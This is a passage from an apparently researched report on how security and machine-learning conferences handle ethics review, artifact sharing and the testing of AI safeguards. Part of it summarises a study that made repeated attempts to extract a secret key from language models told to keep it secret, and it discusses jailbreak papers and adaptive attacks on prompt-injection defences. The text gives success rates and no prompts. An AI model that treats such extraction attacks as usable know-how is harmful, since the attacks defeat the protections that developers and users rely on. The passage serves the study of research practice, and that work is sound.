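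The ethics appendix came closer to responsible-AI research. Authors had to identify everyone the work might affect, including companies, society at large and the research team. They then had to describe the possible harms, what they had done to reduce them, and why they chose to do the research and publish it. For a jailbreak paper, the list might include the model's developer, people a misuser could hurt, and the researchers who had to read the model's harmful answers. It might also include users who will face more refusals if the developer responds with a stricter filter. However, authors could satisfy the rule by mentioning those users, without measuring how often the filter refuses them.

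USENIX expected researchers to report a flaw to the responsible company as soon as they discovered it, and to state in the paper whom they had told and what happened. Papers still needed the appendix even if an ethics board had approved the research, because USENIX did not expect such boards to understand computer security research well.

In its 2025 guidelines, USENIX expected researchers who broke a company's terms of service to justify this in the paper. For 2026, it still expected them to have weighed the risks but accepted that some would prefer to omit the details. Researchers may not want to admit a violation in print because companies can suspend or sue people who test their models without permission. But omitting the details leaves readers with less information to judge the decision to break the terms.

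### From the Menlo Report to ethics committees

Many of these ideas come from the Menlo Report, published in 2012, which adapted principles from medical research to computing. It grew out of arguments about botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers, and whether researchers may infiltrate them. The report has four principles:

- Respect for persons, which includes informed consent and protecting vulnerable people.
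- Beneficence, which means weighing possible harms against benefits and reducing the harms.
- Justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research.
- Respect for law and public interest.

Security conferences were slow to adopt the Menlo Report's ethical guidelines. In *Reflection, Education, Consistency*, Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues (2026) analysed 99 calls for papers from USENIX Security, NDSS, IEEE S&P and CCS, dating back to 1998, and interviewed 20 researchers. USENIX Security added one sentence about ethics to its call in 2013. NDSS followed in 2015, and IEEE S&P and CCS in 2017. No call mentioned the Menlo Report until IEEE S&P's did in 2022, ten years after the report was published. The US Department of Homeland Security has since archived the report without replacing it.

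A scandal at the University of Minnesota sped up these changes. Researchers there had deliberately submitted flawed code to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, without its volunteer developers' consent, to see whether they would accept it. IEEE S&P accepted the resulting paper for 2021, but the researchers withdrew it after a public outcry. Reviewers had advised them to consult their university's ethics board, which decided that the study did not involve human subjects. The experiment plainly depended on how people would react, so the case shows why board approval alone is not enough.

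IEEE S&P and USENIX Security set up research ethics committees in 2022, and NDSS now has one too. CCS leaves ethics review to the senior reviewers in charge of each subject area. A committee normally sees a paper only if an ordinary reviewer flags it. One or two members then read the paper, question the authors and make a recommendation, but the conference chairs decide whether to reject the paper.

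This procedure has two gaps. Reviewers who concentrate on the technical work may fail to flag a problem, and one of Hantke's interviewees suggested that committees also check a random sample. The committee also sees the work only after the researchers have finished it, so it can prevent harm from publication but not from the experiment.

Ethical decisions may also vary between conferences. One interviewee had seen one of the four reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. USENIX Security added philosophers to its committee in 2025 and paired them with technical members. Two interviewees mentioned this approvingly. Outside experts may notice problems that security researchers miss, but they can't make different conferences agree.

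### Looser rules for 2027

For 2027, USENIX Security no longer requires an ethics appendix, though it is "strongly encouraged", and no longer has a category for replication papers, according to its *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026). Reviewers will still consider the ethics of both the research and its implications, and they can ask authors for more information or reject a paper on ethical grounds. USENIX expects most papers to use established methods and need little analysis, which leaves everyone more time for the risky ones.

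This will save a lot of routine writing, but it relies on authors to recognise when their paper is risky. One of Hantke's interviewees said that the papers with the most ethical problems are those whose authors don't realise that ethics applies. Those authors are the least likely to write an optional appendix, so reviewers will again have to notice the problems themselves.

USENIX's dropping of replication papers may matter more for claims about safeguards. In 2026 it invited papers that "verify, refute, or refine prior technical results", including studies of why a replication failed. A researcher who invents an attack that breaks a published defence can still submit it as original work, but one who repeats the original test and gets a different figure no longer has a category to submit it under.

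USENIX kept its rule on artifacts for 2027 and gave authors three more days after the deadline to upload their artifacts. It also named the software it will use to look for invented references and encouraged authors to run it themselves. This check won't catch a paper that tests its defence badly.

In its *Call for Papers* for CCS 2026, ACM SIGSAC required an ethics appendix only for papers with potential ethical concerns, and told authors to add one if in doubt. CCS otherwise followed USENIX's 2026 ethics policy and adopted its own open-science policy. For 2027, IEEE S&P strongly encourages authors to share artifacts, but only after it accepts their paper.

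| Conference | Ethics discussion in the paper | Who examines ethical problems | Artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security 2027 | Encouraged | Reviewers; a committee as of early 2026 | Due within three days of submission, or an explanation |
| CCS 2026 | Required where concerns arise | Senior reviewers for each subject | Open-science policy |
| IEEE S&P 2027 | Not mandatory for all papers as of early 2026 | A committee, as of early 2026 | Encouraged after acceptance |
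| NDSS 2026 | Not mandatory for all papers as of early 2026 | A committee, as of early 2026 | Badges for papers that pass checks |

A team that submits a rejected paper to another conference may therefore have to rewrite its ethics discussion and prepare its code on a different schedule. Half of Hantke's interviewees also complained that the same conference changes its guidelines from year to year. This makes it hard to tell whether a rule worked, because the conference may replace it before anyone has studied the results.

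### How often papers discussed ethics before the mandate

*Ethics in Computer Security Research* (Sri Ramulu, Gonzalez Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on voluntary practice. It covers all 1,154 papers published at the four conferences in 2024, when none of them required an ethics discussion in every paper.

| What the paper contained | Papers | Share of all 1,154 |
|---|---|---|
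| No discussion of ethics | 839 | 72.7% |
| Some discussion of ethics | 315 | 27.3% |
| Any mention of disclosing vulnerabilities | 257 | 22.3% |
| Balancing or reducing risks | 159 | 13.8% |
| The Menlo Report by name | 36 | 3.1% |
| Fairness or equity | 18 | 1.6% |
| Protection of vulnerable people | 11 | 1.0% |

The 839 papers without an ethics discussion did not necessarily break a rule or do anything unethical. Most of them offered theory, proofs, system designs or methods for detecting flaws, and did not report particular vulnerabilities or study people. Of the 116 papers that involved human subjects, 102 discussed ethics, compared with only 213 of the other 1,038, or about a fifth. Security researchers evidently associated ethics much more with experiments on people than with the effects of what they built.

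Three researchers worked out the coding together, but after the first 460 papers only one person coded each paper, and the lead researcher rechecked a random tenth. They may also have missed discussions that used unfamiliar words. Hantke and colleagues made a rougher count by searching the same year's papers for terms related to ethics, which they found in 22.3% of them. The similar results are reassuring because the methods are so different. CCS, whose 2024 call gave the least guidance, had the lowest share at 16.5%, and USENIX Security had the highest at 28.3%. Guidance may have raised the share, but the conferences also publish different mixes of subjects.

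The count of 18 papers on fairness doesn't measure how many papers tested a safeguard on different groups. Sri Ramulu and colleagues looked for the Menlo Report's principle of justice, which covers matters such as the burden a study places on marginalised people. A study could treat its participants fairly and still report only an average error rate for its filter, or it could report error rates for ten dialects without using the word "ethics".

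### What happened when USENIX made the discussion mandatory

In 2025, USENIX Security became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. Many authors missed the change. Hantke and colleagues report that the conference rejected more than 20% of submissions in the first submission cycle on ethics-related grounds, mainly because the ethics section was missing.

*An Analysis of the Peer Review Process in Security* (Doupé, 2025) quotes the conference chairs' totals for the year. Of 2,385 submissions, the chairs rejected 350 for breaking the submission rules, 245 in the first cycle and 105 in the second. If those 245 were more than 20% of the first cycle, that cycle had fewer than 1,225 submissions and the second had more than 1,160. The rate of rejection for rule violations would then have fallen to about 9% or less in the second cycle.

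Authors clearly learned to include the section. The figures don't show whether they thought harder about ethics, because the figures cover every kind of rule violation, including formatting errors. For comparison, *NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) lists 58 papers that NDSS rejected without review in the same year, out of 1,311 valid submissions, or about 4%.

More than half of the 20 researchers interviewed said that ethics sections helped them reflect on their work. One had thought about ethics more for USENIX Security than for any other conference, and now uses that analysis as a starting point for later papers. But two junior researchers said they had copied wording from other papers or had a language model write the section. A former chair said that "almost anyone I've talked to hates" the requirement, mainly because of the rejections.

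Another senior researcher compared strict enforcement to complicated password rules, which led people to reuse passwords and choose weaker ones. The comparison is apt because a conference can easily detect a missing section but not a thoughtless one. Interviews with twenty volunteers can't establish how common box-ticking was, and people who agree to be interviewed about ethics probably care about it more than most. But if even some of them took shortcuts, the practice is unlikely to be rare.

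Hantke and colleagues still recommend an ethics section for every paper, with clearly defined exceptions. They suggest turning USENIX's questions about stakeholders, impacts, mitigations and the decision to proceed into a short checklist to help authors decide whether they need to write more. This seems better than a compulsory page or none. A theorist could finish the checklist in a few minutes, while a team that had attacked a live chatbot would at least have to consider whom it might have affected.

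### What an artifact check can show

Rules about artifacts are easier to enforce because someone can check whether the code is there. For 2026, USENIX warned that it would reject even an accepted paper if its authors withheld their artifacts without a satisfactory reason. Acceptable exceptions included interview transcripts and unpatched flaws. The secartifacts *Submission instructions* for the conference called for a permanent link and ruled out personal websites and GitHub, where owners can delete or change their files. This should prevent many of the broken links and empty pages that Lent and colleagues found.

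Conferences award up to three badges. "Available" means people can get the artifacts, and "functional" means the code runs as described. "Reproduced" means the evaluators used the code to obtain the paper's main results. secartifacts lists all three badges for papers at NDSS 2026. USENIX Security made only the availability check compulsory.

A page of statistics titled *USENIX Security* gives the number of artifacts with each badge.

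| Year | Artifacts evaluated | Available | Functional | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 114 | 107 | 98 | 65 |
| 2023 | 140 | 138 | 119 | 96 |
| 2024 | 142 | 142 | 126 | 99 |
| 2025 | 394 | 394 | 204 | 150 |

The share of artifacts with the "reproduced" badge fell from 70% in 2024 to 38% in 2025, although the number with the badge rose by half. The lower share probably doesn't reflect a collapse in quality. USENIX introduced its open-science policy in 2025, and the number of artifacts nearly tripled. Many of the additional authors may have wanted only the compulsory badge, so a missing "reproduced" badge doesn't mean that someone tried and failed to repeat the results.

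Reproducing a result doesn't confirm the claim built on it. If a developer tested a defence only on a fixed list of attacks, an evaluator who runs the same list on the same code will get the same low attack success rate. The paper will earn its reproducibility badge even if an adaptive attack would break the defence. Likewise, rerunning a flawed bias benchmark will produce the same flawed score.

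Artifacts can still help expose a weak claim later, because other researchers can attack the defence itself instead of rebuilding it from a description. The 2026 rules helped with this by making acceptance depend on keeping the artifacts public. But the evaluators' job was to check the authors' experiment, and looking for a better attack could take much longer than the review period allows.

### Faults in papers that passed review

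*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) offers the most direct evidence of what reviewers let through. It examined 72 papers that used or tested large language models in security research, published in 2023 and 2024 at the four security conferences and four software-engineering ones. Two members of a 15-person team checked each paper for nine common faults. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7% of the faults.

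The most common fault was failing to identify the model precisely. Companies update a model without changing its name, so "GPT-4" can refer to several versions that behave differently. This fault affected all of the work in 53 papers and part of the work in another nine, and none of the 62 discussed it. In 34 papers, the researchers drew conclusions about other models, often larger ones, without enough evidence. Another 15 definitely or probably relied on unvalidated labels from a language model, though nine of these acknowledged the problem.

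Some of the figures are uncertain. By the widest count, data leakage, where a model may have seen the test material during training, affected 47 papers. In 27 of those, leakage was only likely, typically because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. Neither the reviewers nor the original researchers could confirm or rule it out, because they could not inspect most commercial models' training data.

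To find out how much the choice of model version matters, Evertz and colleagues gave several models a key, told them to keep it secret and made 1,000 attempts to extract it from each, using 16 kinds of attack. The attacks succeeded 4.63% of the time against one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 16.11% against another. A developer who tested the more vulnerable version without a defence and the less vulnerable version with one could report a 71% drop in successful attacks, even if the defence did nothing.

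The differences were even larger for a downloadable model. People often compress these models by storing their internal numbers less precisely, so that they run on cheaper computers. The same attacks succeeded 18.21% of the time against one uncompressed copy of CodeLlama and 69.52% against the most compressed version from the same distributor. With milder (8-bit) compression, the rate was 14.29% for one distributor's copy and 63.27% for another's. Evertz and colleagues observe that strongly compressed models appear more vulnerable, but the attacks extracted the key from one distributor's Llama 2 less often when it was strongly compressed (1.61%) than when it was uncompressed (6.14%).

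Versions also differed as content moderators. In a test on tweets from three periods of online hatred, one version of GPT-4 missed 18% of the hateful tweets and another missed 59%. But the second version wrongly flagged fewer tweets, and 96% of the tweets it flagged were hateful according to the dataset, compared with 87% for the first.

The differences seem to arise partly because newer versions define hate more narrowly. The dataset and the older GPT-4 both labeled an obscene tweet insulting an unvaccinated person as hateful, but GPT-4.1 classified it as merely toxic because it didn't incite violence or hatred. A paper that named only "GPT-4" would therefore leave readers unsure how well the filter worked and what it counted as hate. Evertz and colleagues acknowledge that better instructions might have reduced the differences.

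A conference could easily fix this fault by requiring papers to state the exact model version, the date of access and the level of compression. A reviewer can check for those details in a minute. An exact version number won't let anyone repeat a test after the company retires that version, but it would at least show when two papers had tested different systems.

The papers predate the open-science rules that USENIX introduced in 2025, so the study can't show whether those rules have helped. Evertz and colleagues also focused on nine faults that language models have introduced or made worse. A paper could avoid all nine and still test a defence against a weak attacker or report only average error rates.

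### Checklists at machine-learning conferences

Machine-learning conferences have relied more on short statements and checklists. NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring a statement about each paper's effects on society in 2020. It replaced the statement with a checklist a year later, and by 2024 papers submitted without the checklist faced rejection. The questions cover the paper's limitations, whether others could reproduce the experiments, how uncertain the results are, and whether the authors discuss both harmful and beneficial effects. Authors may answer "no" if they explain why. Several of Hantke's interviewees suggested that security conferences adopt similar templates to reduce rejections over formalities.

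ICML has required an impact statement since 2024, but it offered a standard sentence for authors who saw nothing that needed special attention, to the effect that the work aims to advance machine learning and may have many consequences, none of which they feel they must highlight. This spares authors from inventing implausible dangers for a theorem, but it also gives official approval to the minimal answer that security researchers worried about. ICLR, where Hönig and colleagues presented their attack on Glaze, has had a code of ethics but left the ethics statement optional.

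The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main language-technology conferences, asks questions closer to the concerns of responsible-AI research. By 2024 it required a section on limitations, and its checklist asked which languages and demographic groups a dataset covered and what was known about the people who labelled it. Jigsaw's failure to document Perspective's annotators would have been obvious on that checklist. NeurIPS and the ACL also let reviewers refer a paper to specialist ethics reviewers, much as security conferences do.

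On dialect coverage and adaptive attacks, the checklists do more to inform readers about a claim than to strengthen it. Their questions can reveal that a test covered only standard English, but researchers can honestly state that limitation instead of adding a second dialect. The NeurIPS checklist has no question about whether a defence has faced an adaptive attack.

FAccT and AIES, two conferences on AI's social and ethical effects, have influenced standards mainly through the research they publish. FAccT published Jacobs and Wallach's work on measurement validity, and AIES published *Actionable Auditing*, the follow-up to the Gender Shades study. SaTML, an IEEE conference that began in 2023, accepts work on both attacks and fairness. Reviewers from both traditions may read a paper submitted there, which could help, but a paper on prompt injection may still not study false refusals, even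 if it shares a session with a fairness paper.

### Whether stricter rules for claims would work

Conferences could require an adaptive attack for every new defence. The case for this is that other tests have very limited value, as Carlini and colleagues argue, and that many defences failed soon after publication. But developers would be attacking their own defences, and they have little reason to do it well. In the test of Progent described earlier, the adapted attack did worse than the standard one. That test would still have satisfied a rule that required only "an adaptive attack".

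A more useful rule would require authors to report how they designed the attack, how many queries and how much computing power it used, and whether it could defeat an undefended model. An attack that can't do that is too weak to test a safeguard. Reviewers could then judge the effort as well as the result. The rule still couldn't replace attacks by outsiders, who have more to gain from success.

Conferences would find it harder to require every paper to report error rates for separate groups. A paper about protecting a password may have no relevant groups, and a team with limited money can't test a filter in every language. The case for requiring these rates is much stronger when a paper recommends a filter for public use. Such a paper could at least report false refusals for one dialect or profession where earlier studies found high rates, and explain the choice.

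A yes-or-no question is a poor way to check measurement validity, since authors will nearly always say that their test measures what they meant to measure. A conference could ask for narrower evidence. If a paper used a language model to judge which attacks succeeded, it could report the model's error rates for each system compared, as Chouldechova and colleagues recommend. Reporting these rates would have improved the papers that relied on unvalidated labels.

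All these checks happen before publication, but many claims are refuted later. USENIX's 2026 call contained no procedure for correcting or marking a paper whose defence someone later broke. In practice, the refutation appears as a separate paper, often at another conference, so readers who find the original through a search may never see it. A paper usually stays in the record when only its conclusion turns out to be wrong. The Linux paper was withdrawn from its conference because of how the researchers had behaved.

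It is often right to leave a paper in place after its defence has been refuted. Researchers may still learn something from the defence, and the developers may have tested it honestly by the standards of the time. Removing every paper that later research supersedes would also erase part of the field's history. But a conference could add a note to the original with a link to the refutation. Some security conferences have already printed a statement on the first page of papers whose ethics were in dispute. One interviewee pointed out that such statements don't appear on the copies that authors post elsewhere, so a note about a failed defence would need to be on those copies too.
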